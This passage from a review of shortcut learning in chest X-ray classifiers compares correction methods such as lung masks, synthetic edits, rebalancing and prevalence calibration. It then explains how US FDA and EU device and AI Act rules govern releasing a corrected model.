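Bassi and Attux describe a similar case in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. Their system outlines the lungs before it classifies the X-ray. Its heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists consider important, but the experiments still showed bias from the dataset.

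The best reply is that the masks did help. A correction can work even if the heat map is a poor measure of its success, and the person who draws the mask may care only whether the correction works. The measure was also strict. For each image, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of the hottest pixels as the mask contained and calculated how much they overlapped with the mask. A network that recognised a disease from one small sign inside a large mask would score badly, because most of the selected pixels would be unimportant ones from anywhere in the image.

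Heat maps are still useful for finding shortcuts that have a location, such as the side markers in the COVID-19 audit. DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not use a model until someone has examined it with explanation methods. This is compatible with Viviano and colleagues' findings, as long as the examiners use experiments, not the maps, to judge whether a correction worked.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

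Swapping a side marker requires only basic image editing, but adding a believable pneumonia to a healthy lung is much harder. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this by combining two existing image generators without further training. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short text, such as "right pleural effusion". The software adds random noise to the X-ray, then removes it step by step while steering the image towards the text. A setting called strength controls how much noise it adds, and so how much of the original image can change.

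To check the results, the team used the software to add each of eight conditions separately to 100 X-rays without any findings. Two radiologists each read 400 of the resulting 800 images without knowing which condition the software was supposed to add. For six of the conditions, the radiologists found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of the images. They found emphysema in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70%, so the team dropped both.

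Cooke and colleagues report that 93% of the images looked realistic, but this figure is probably too high. They counted an image as artificial only if a radiologist's optional free-text note suggested it. The radiologists also saw no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

Unrequested changes are a greater problem for testing. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most other conditions, and in 92% of those for oedema (fluid in the lungs), which heart failure often causes. If a classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises after someone adds a lung mass to an image, the reason may be that the heart in the image is now larger.

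Even with that caution, the tests of four existing classifiers are informative. Cooke and colleagues added one finding at a time and recorded how far the scores for the other findings moved in percentile rank among all patients. All four classifiers gave higher scores to findings that had not been added. In Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points. The classifiers seem to have learned that patients with one abnormality often have others, which is true of many patients but is not evidence that a given patient has a specific finding, such as a hernia.

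The team then trained a new classifier on real X-rays from 20,000 patients in ChestX-ray14, together with 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of a public classifier trained only on real images from the same collection:

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
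| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.91 | no labels |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The gains outside the training hospital are mostly small, but they occur in ten of eleven comparisons. On a fourth collection, which had supplied the generator's training images, performance improved for five findings and again got slightly worse for lung mass. Other differences between the two classifiers' training could explain part of the gain.

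The new classifier also reacted much less to unrelated findings in the altered X-rays. This is weaker evidence than the external scores, because RoentMod produced images for both the training and the test. The training also introduced a new fault. The classifier tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present, because each synthetic X-ray had only one added finding. This could harm patients who have both.

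Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object on principle to using image generators, because this explains one black box with another. If an edited X-ray changes the prediction, the cause may be the classifier or a quirk of the generator. Their method uses no generator. For a healthy image, it finds a similar one that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies the pixels that were sufficient for that label. It then shifts the values in a small region of the healthy image towards the values of those pixels until the prediction changes.

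In tests on brain scans and skin photographs, the edits stayed closer to the original images than edits made by generators. The edits don't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues see this as part of their purpose, since an audit should expose a classifier that diagnoses a tumour after a medically meaningless change. But a clinician would find such an edit harder to interpret than an added effusion. A developer could reasonably use both kinds of test.

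### Corrections without explanations

Explanation-driven correction also has to compete with methods that never show anyone an explanation. Three recent studies tested such methods on chest X-rays.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert images. They selected the training images so that patient sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis.

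Feature disentanglement, a more elaborate method, splits the network's summary of the image into two parts. The network predicts effusion from one part and sex from the other, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the parts. Müller and Berens tried several measures of dependence, including distance correlation and mutual information. They also tried adversarial training, which pushes the network towards a summary from which sex can't be predicted.

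| Training | AUC, ordinary test images | AUC, link reversed | Sex guessed from the effusion part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The first row shows why a test needs images in which the link is reversed. The uncorrected network's AUC of 0.79 looks respectable, and it stayed the same when Müller and Berens removed the link from the test images. Only reversing the link reduced it to slightly worse than guessing.

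Rebalancing achieved nearly all of the improvement and took about two minutes of training, compared with 52 for mutual information. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the part of the summary meant for effusion (50% is chance). After rebalancing, that part still contained information about sex, and the model might come to rely on it again if trained further.

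These methods need a label for the shortcut on every training image. Rebalancing also needs some patients whose diagnosis differs from the one the shortcut predicts. In the first COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues audited, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a developer would have no images from such patients to repeat.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) presents a method that avoids labelling every image. A "teacher" network learns from a small set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the rest, and training penalises it when its predictions differ from the teacher's at the final output or at several earlier layers. The earlier layers matter because a network can pick up a shortcut there. When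 Boland and colleagues applied the penalty only to the final output, the student relied on the shortcut much more.

Their X-ray task was pneumothorax, again on CheXpert, with about 2,900 training images. They added noise or a small square to the images of one class, so that the mark predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The teacher had 20% of the images, without any marks. They then tested the students on 1,000 unmarked images from a hospital in Boston:

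| Training | AUC, noise | AUC, square in a fixed place | AUC, square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on marked images | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| With the teacher | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A network trained on unmarked images reached 0.74, so the teacher prevented nearly all the loss in performance. The competing methods all altered the training images, for instance by covering or mixing parts of them. On CheXpert test images where the noise was present but no longer predicted the disease, the student's sensitivity still differed considerably between patients whose images had the noise and those whose images did not.

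The weak point is that a clean set of images would be hard to obtain outside an experiment. Boland and colleagues added the marks themselves, so they knew which images were free of them. But the pneumothorax images in such collections often show chest drains, as they mention in their introduction. Their "clean" teacher may therefore have learned to detect drains and passed this on to the student. Testing on the Boston images would not necessarily reveal this, because doctors there also treat pneumothorax with drains.

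Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, dealt with the drains themselves. They see a shortcut as a problem of calibration. If 75% of the patients with a drain have pneumothorax and 25% of those without a drain do, a network learns a different starting probability for each group. Their remedy leaves the network alone and adjusts its scores afterwards, as if the disease were equally common in both groups:

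$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the share of patients in group $g$ who have the disease in the training data, and $\pi^*$ is the common share chosen for both groups. Suppose two patients' lungs look equally ambiguous, but the network gives the patient with a drain a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3) and the one without a probability of 0.25 (odds of 1/3). With $\pi^*$ at 0.5, the adjustment divides the first patient's odds by 3 and multiplies the second's by 3, so both have a probability of 0.5. In practice, Kina and Petersen estimate the adjustment for each group from validation data.

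Such a network has the most trouble telling sick patients without drains from healthy patients with them. On CheXpert, the adjustment raised the AUC for this comparison from 0.23 to 0.73. For the easy comparison, between sick patients with drains and healthy patients without them, Kina and Petersen write that the AUC also rose to 0.73, but their table lists it as 0.995 before the adjustment, so it fell. Some fall is expected, because the network can no longer use the drain to classify these patients correctly. Encouragingly, the network had also learned real signs of pneumothorax, and a developer could recover them without retraining.

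The adjustment can also go too far. For one of two large pretrained networks, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on the hard comparison and fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the easy one. The network now does better where drains are misleading, so a drain probably counts as evidence against pneumothorax. The test sets had only 100 images each, and another classifier had supplied most of the drain labels for CheXpert. The method also requires knowing, for every future patient, whether the image shows a drain.

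### What people have to supply

None of these studies compared its method with corrections that clinicians made after seeing a model's explanations. Müller and Berens discuss explanation-based penalties but did not test them. Boland and colleagues compared their method only with altered images and with methods that give more weight to difficult patients or groups. Kina and Petersen came closest, with an adjustment that did better on a second pneumothorax collection than a method by Saab and colleagues that uses boxes around the diseased area as training data. But nobody draws those boxes in response to a faulty explanation.

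The methods do differ clearly in what they require from people:

| Method | What people must supply | Can it remove a shortcut that nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | The relevant region on training images | Yes, if it lies outside the region |
| Altered X-rays | A list of findings that the generator can add | Only if it involves a listed finding |
| Rebalancing or disentanglement | A shortcut label for every training image | No |
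| Specialist teacher | A small set of images without the shortcut | Only if the set happens to be free of it |
| Prevalence calibration | Shortcut labels for validation images and every new patient | No |

The advantage of masks is that a radiologist who outlines the lungs excludes every marker, arrow and label around them without having to know that the model uses any of them. Once someone has identified the shortcut, however, drawing outlines may be a poor use of the radiologist's time. If a physician notices that a model relies on chest drains, staff can instead label the drains and then rebalance the data or adjust the scores.

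A fair comparison would start with one faulty classifier and give two groups of clinicians the same total number of hours. One group would correct the classifier's heat maps, while the other would name the shortcut and label it on as many images as possible. Researchers would then test both corrected models on images from other hospitals, including images of sick patients without the shortcut and healthy patients with it.

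## What US device rules require of a corrected classifier

A developer that has removed a shortcut from a classifier may need permission to give hospitals the new version. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises diagnostic software as a medical device, it authorises the version it reviewed. To make a significant change, the developer needs either a new submission or a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the agency has already authorised. These rules do not apply to software that is not a device.

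### When diagnostic software is a device

A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one from 6 January and differs from it only by a minor correction about time-critical decisions. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

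1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

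The guidance does not bind anyone, but the criteria themselves come from the statute.

Software that analyses a medical image to help with diagnosis fails the first criterion, so it is always a device, however good its explanations are. One of the FDA's examples is software that identifies whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign. The agency counts X-rays, scans, dermatology photographs and pathology slides as medical images, as well as pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. A radiologist's written report on an image counts instead as medical information, so software can use it without failing the first criterion.

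Whether a model that works from patient records is a device depends on its inputs and the decision it supports. Repeated measurements form a pattern, so the FDA treats as a device any software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. The ward model in the survey by Brown, Oguss and colleagues would probably be a device too, because it uses many repeated measurements to predict death or intensive care within 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device even if it uses only information already in the record.

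It is less clear whether the FDA would regulate the pneumonia model with the asthma term. The model uses single measurements and X-ray findings that a doctor has already described. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, which suggests that a risk score alone need not trigger enforcement. But it does regulate software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, and it might consider the decision to admit a pneumonia patient similarly urgent. If the model were not regulated, a developer could set the asthma term to zero without asking the FDA, whereas a very similar edit, disabling the patch prototypes in a commercial skin classifier, could require a submission.

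### What a clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion sounds like a demand for explanations, but most of what it asks for is documentation. The FDA recommends that developers provide, in the software or its labelling:

- the product's purpose, including its intended users and patients
- the inputs it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have
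- a plain account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input.

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the patients represented resemble their own. Developers may take a different approach if it also allows independent review. The agency wants developers to avoid information overload by showing the most important information first and offering more detail where appropriate, which is similar to what clinicians in the surveys requested.

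A heat map would meet only a small part of this list. It doesn't show whose images the developers used or how often the model is wrong. The FDA does expect some account of how the logic applied to the patient. In one of its examples, software uses the written mammogram report and other records to suggest follow-up options. The software fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't see which inputs it considered, what the datasets contained and how the developers split them, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A local explanation supplies the last of these. The FDA weighs the three gaps together, so it's unclear from the example whether the software would fail if only that information were missing.

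Documentation of this kind may expose some faults better than a heat map. The Frankfurt physicians noticed growing bone in their heat maps, but the team understood the age shortcut only after checking where the images came from. A doctor who read in the labelling that every patient in the pneumonia data had been in hospital could work out that the model does not estimate the risk of treatment at home. However, the FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice.

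The FDA reasons that clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion whatever it displays. The agency connects this with automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. It also considers how much of the task the software automates. The concern about time is sensible, but having enough time does not always stop clinicians from following bad advice, since those in the Jabbour trial followed biased predictions with no real patient waiting.

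### Changes agreed in advance

Most US diagnostic software reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. New kinds of device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. After clearance, the maker must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that often retrains its classifier could therefore need many submissions.

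Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2022. The agency's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it issued that August to replace a December 2024 version. A maker can choose to submit a plan with its device, and if the agency authorises both, the maker can later carry out the changes listed in the plan without filing again.

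Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts of a plan under the August text:

1. The description of modifications lists specific, limited and verifiable changes, such as better measured performance, compatibility with more kinds of input, or better performance for a defined group of patients. All of them must stay within the device's intended use.
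2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release of the update, including when to return to the old version.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol limits the risks. The risks include unintended bias.

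The plan must also specify whether each change is manual or automatic, and whether it is global or local. In a manual change, a person reviews or decides something before the update goes live. In an automatic change, software handles the whole process, and developers also call this continuous learning. A global change goes to every hospital that uses the device, while a local change adapts the device to a single site or patient.

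The guidance allows automatic changes, but they have been slow to appear. In late 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. A year later, in *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) was still asking what limits a plan should place on automatic updates and how makers should tell users about them.

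The labelling may have to tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan. According to Brown and Szewczyk, after each update it should also summarise what changed, the evidence for the change, and the inputs or outputs affected. Each new version also needs a new device identifier. These requirements matter for explanation-driven correction because a radiologist who reported a fault would otherwise have no way of knowing whether the model she is using still has it.

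If a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device can become "adulterated" or "misbranded", legal terms for products that cannot lawfully be sold. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, describes two conditions for releasing a change under the plan. The plan must list the change, and the maker must follow the plan's methods and meet its performance requirements. If both conditions are met, the maker records the change in its quality system, its procedures for designing and producing devices, and releases it. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually lead to a new submission.

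### A film marker in a cleared classifier

Suppose a company has clearance for software that flags suspected pneumonia on adult chest X-rays. Radiologists report that its heat maps often highlight the film marker of one hospital, which supplied most of the pneumonia cases in the training data. The company digitally erases the marker from a set of X-rays and the pneumonia scores fall, which shows that the model relies on the marker. The company then has radiologists outline the lungs on several thousand images and retrains the model with a penalty for relying on anything outside the outlines.

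Without a plan, the company would almost certainly need a new 510(k) before releasing the corrected model. This is a fairly safe inference, because the correction is meant to change which patients the software flags. With a plan, whether it needs one depends on what the company wrote in the plan before anyone knew about the marker. In the table, "text" marks kinds of change that the August guidance, as Brown and Szewczyk describe it, addresses directly, and "inference" marks those it does not.

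| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more X-rays to improve accuracy | Yes | Text: better measured performance |
| Improve accuracy on X-rays without the marker | Probably | Inference from "defined subpopulation" |
| Retrain with lung outlines and a penalty | Probably, if the protocol specifies the method | Inference from the rules on retraining |
| Accept X-rays from more types of machine | Yes, within stated specifications | Text: wider input compatibility |
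| Remove any shortcut that users report | Probably not | Inference: changes must be specific and verifiable |
| Add a prediction of future heart failure | No | Text: a new predictive claim needs a submission |
| Give results directly to patients | No | Text: the skin-lesion example excludes this |

The fifth row is the main difficulty for explanation-driven correction. A plan has to specify changes in advance, but explanation-driven correction is useful partly because it finds faults that nobody anticipated. None of the guidance's six worked scenarios, as Brown and Szewczyk summarise them, deals with a shortcut. A company could try to describe the fault more generally, for instance as "dependence on text, markers and other content outside the body", and specify how it will measure and reduce that dependence. This seems specific enough to test, but it is unknown whether the FDA would accept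 it.

The acceptance criteria could also block a good correction. Suppose the protocol requires the new version to find at least as many pneumonia cases as the cleared version on a fixed set of test images. The numbers below are invented:

| Pneumonia patients | Found by cleared version | Found by corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 160 with the marker | 152 (95%) | 132 (82.5%) |
| 40 without the marker | 20 (50%) | 32 (80%) |
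| All 200 | 172 (86%) | 164 (82%) |

The corrected model fails because it finds eight fewer cases overall. Yet at a hospital that doesn't use the marker, it would find about 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the cleared version. The company can't simply choose a better test after seeing this result, because most changes to a plan also require a new submission.

It could have avoided the problem by writing separate criteria for images with and without the marker, or at least by using test images from many hospitals. Brown and Szewczyk's list of the protocol's contents includes test data from multiple sites, kept separate from training data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) similarly recommended that test data generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The protocol must also include checks that the update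 doesn't worsen features it wasn't meant to change. A company that lists "better performance without the marker" therefore has to consider how much performance it will accept losing on images with the marker, since some of that performance came from the shortcut.

Under the rule on predicates, a competitor that uses this classifier as its predicate must compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which here is the version that relied on the marker. The corrected version can serve as the predicate only after it has its own clearance.

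If the plan doesn't cover the correction, the faulty version may stay in use while the company prepares a submission. This delay is the strongest safety objection to the rules. But the corrections in the chest X-ray studies sometimes did nothing or introduced new faults, and a company that could release every correction immediately would pass those failures on to patients. A plan with good tests can shorten the delay while still requiring each correction to be checked before release.

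### Retraining at the bedside

Suppose the software lets a radiologist redraw a heat map during her shift and retrains itself on her drawing before the next patient. If no plan authorises this retraining, each drawing leaves the hospital using a new model that the FDA has not reviewed.

A significant change outside a plan generally requires a submission, so the bedside loop creates a legal problem. It also omits checks that a protocol requires. Nobody has tested the new model on images kept separate from training or checked that it still meets its acceptance criteria, and the accuracy figures in the labelling describe the earlier model. If ten hospitals use the loop, they soon have ten different models under one product name, and when one of those models misses a pneumonia, the maker may be unable to reconstruct it.

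Under the August text, a plan could in principle authorise automatic, local updates, but the maker would have to specify their limits and have the software run every test before an update took effect. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Meeting these requirements would rarely be worthwhile for one radiologist's drawing. A single outline should change little in a model trained on thousands of images, and a large change would be a reason for concern.

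The radiologist can still record her objection under these rules, because storing her outline does not change the device. The maker can collect outlines from many radiologists, retrain a copy of the model, test it, and, if the plan allows, release it as a manual, global change.

### An update made under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update of this kind, made to Fibresolve. The team includes staff of Fibresolve's maker. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from similar conditions. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, together with a PCCP. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the first version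 when that information is missing.

The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients as the study that supported the original authorisation. None of these patients had supplied training data.

| All 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease recognised (of 83) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it recognised (of 217) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The second version recognised three more patients with the disease and gave three fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. But the plan required only that it meet the original performance targets and be "non-inferior", meaning that the confidence interval for the difference between versions had to exclude a loss of ten percentage points or more. For recognising the disease, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed.

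A ten-point margin like this would help the company with the film marker, because its model's overall loss of four points could fall within the margin with enough test patients. But it would also allow an update that made the model slightly worse for no good reason. Ten points is generous for a test that detects the disease in fewer than half of the patients who have it.

Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison precise, since any difference must come from the software. But it can't expose a shortcut that both versions use in those patients' scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared results by hospital, scanner manufacturer and patient group, which might reveal a large fault of that kind, but their results include no test in which they removed or altered a suspected shortcut. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions recognised only 11.8%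 of those with the disease, so the new inputs did not help with the cases hardest to identify from a scan.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they found 794 devices and that 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

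Dabek and colleagues also looked at what was publicly reported about each of the 43 plans:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The FDA sees documents that the public does not, so a plan may include details that are missing from the public record. A radiology department may therefore be unable to find out from that record whether a vendor could fix a shortcut quickly. Among plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, while only 33% used a notice in the software itself, where a radiologist would be most likely to see it.

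Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and think that unidentified barriers remain. One plausible reason is that the first final guidance on plans for AI came out only in December 2024, when nearly two of the three years they studied had passed. Another is that a maker has to know in advance what it will want to change. The figures don't show how many of the 43 makers have updated a device under their plan, or whether any plan would cover a correction that started with a clinician's objection. Interest is growing outside the United States. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised common principles for such plans.

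### The draft on lifecycle management

A plan covers changes that the maker expects. In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices from design to use in hospitals. On transparency, the draft recommends that makers disclose in the labelling that a device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, how they developed and tested the model, and its known limitations. It suggests a "model card", a short structured summary, as one way to present this information. Like the fourth criterion for decision support, the draft emphasises facts about the model and the evidence for it, but here those facts accompany a device that the agency has reviewed.

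According to Guerrieri's summary, the draft also advises makers to have a plan for monitoring a device after release, because changes in the input data can reduce its performance in ways that are hard to notice. Monitoring could catch some shortcuts. If a hospital replaced its film markers, a classifier that relied on the old ones would start missing cases, and comparing its outputs with final diagnoses should reveal the decline. As long as the markers stayed the same, however, performance would look steady and monitoring would miss the shortcut. Clinicians' objections to the classifier's explanations could still reveal it, because they don't depend on a drop in accuracy.

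The draft was still not final in April 2026, when Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the agency was reviewing comments and planned to issue a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). Until it does, the recommendations are only a proposal, though makers preparing a submission have good reason to follow them. Tarver also said that makers must train and validate their algorithms on data that reflect the patients the device is for.

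### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Some hospitals build their own image classifiers, which meet the definition of a device just as commercial ones do, because the four criteria concern what the software does, not who wrote it. However, the resulting duties fall mainly on manufacturers, a term the FDA defines in its general device regulations and a separate policy on software and mobile apps.

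Under those regulations, licensed practitioners who make or alter a device solely for use in their own practice do not have to register with the agency. A radiologist who writes a small program for her own patients has a good claim to this exemption. A hospital group that runs a classifier across several sites has a less certain claim, and a hospital that sells or gives its model to others has a much weaker one. A hospital should get legal advice before assuming that in-house software is exempt.

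Retraining a vendor's cleared classifier is even riskier for a hospital. The vendor's authorisation does not cover the hospital's changes unless they exactly follow the vendor's predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The hospital may also take on a manufacturer's responsibilities for the new version, although this too is an inference from the general rules. If its radiologists see that the heat maps highlight a film marker, it is safer to send the vendor the images and evidence, and to stop relying on the affected outputs in the meantime.

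## What EU law requires of a corrected classifier

If the company whose pneumonia classifier relies on a film marker sells the software in the European Union, two laws apply. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats the classifier as a medical device. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties specific to AI, such as human oversight. Together they determine who may change the model and what must happen before a new version reaches patients, though neither mentions explanation-driven correction.

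### When a classifier is high-risk

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. A separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, with similar rules, covers classifiers of pathology slides. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. The pneumonia risk model with the asthma term would almost certainly be a device in the EU, though its status in the United States is doubtful.

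The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

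The AI Act builds on this system. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Annex I lists both device regulations, and nearly every diagnostic classifier needs assessment by a notified body, so nearly all are high-risk.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), published in June 2025, is the official guidance on how the laws fit together. It is a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, and the board that coordinates the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a commentary on the guidance, the AI Act does not change a product's device class. A class IIa classifier, a moderate risk under device law, can therefore be "high-risk" under the AI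 Act. The maker can handle the AI Act's duties within its existing quality system, technical documentation and conformity assessment, as long as these fully cover both sets of requirements.

### What users must be able to understand and reject

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here usually the hospital. The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could create a risk to health. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and relevant facts about the training data. If the system can produce information that helps to explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability.

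For the company with the film marker, the duty to disclose known risks matters more than the duty about explanations. Once the company has confirmed that the marker inflates the pneumonia score, it would struggle to justify leaving the marker out of the instructions.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider, the AI Act's term for the company that develops and markets it, must design it so that they can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

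- understand its capacities and limits, and detect and address anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14's provision on automation bias is weaker than the evidence calls for. It requires awareness of the bias but doesn't require anyone to measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, and there is little reason to think that knowing about the bias would have protected them.

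Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and inform the provider of problems. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must also notify the authorities and suspend its use.

A separate article on staff training already applies, though the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, relaxed it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could use this training to explain that patient demographics can bias a model, which most participants in the Jabbour trial did not know.

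### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If the system continues to learn after it reaches the market, its developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must take measures against any such feedback loop that remains.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier flags an X-ray because of the film marker, and a busy radiologist accepts the result. If the software stores the accepted result as a correct label, the next version trains on one more example linking the marker to pneumonia. Accepted explanations can also feed back into training. MEDebiaser saves a heat map as an outline when a physician accepts it, so a careless acceptance could train the model to repeat its mistake.

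It is unclear whether this rule covers a company that collects corrections for three months and then retrains its model offline. The model doesn't learn while in use, but the risk is the same, so a cautious company would apply the same safeguards.

### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change the provider did not foresee in the first assessment that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the US system of predetermined change control plans. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports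 that the official guidance also covers predetermined changes.

As in the United States, advance planning is little help with a fault that nobody foresaw. But under the EU definition, an unforeseen change is substantial only if it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Retraining the pneumonia classifier with lung outlines leaves its purpose unchanged but probably affects compliance, since it changes the accuracy that Article 15 regulates. It is unclear from the definition whether only changes for the worse count, and a correction often improves results for some patients and worsens them for others.

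The device rules also require a maker to tell its notified body about any planned substantial change to its quality system or the range of devices it covers. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve every change that could affect safety or performance, and it decides whether the device needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

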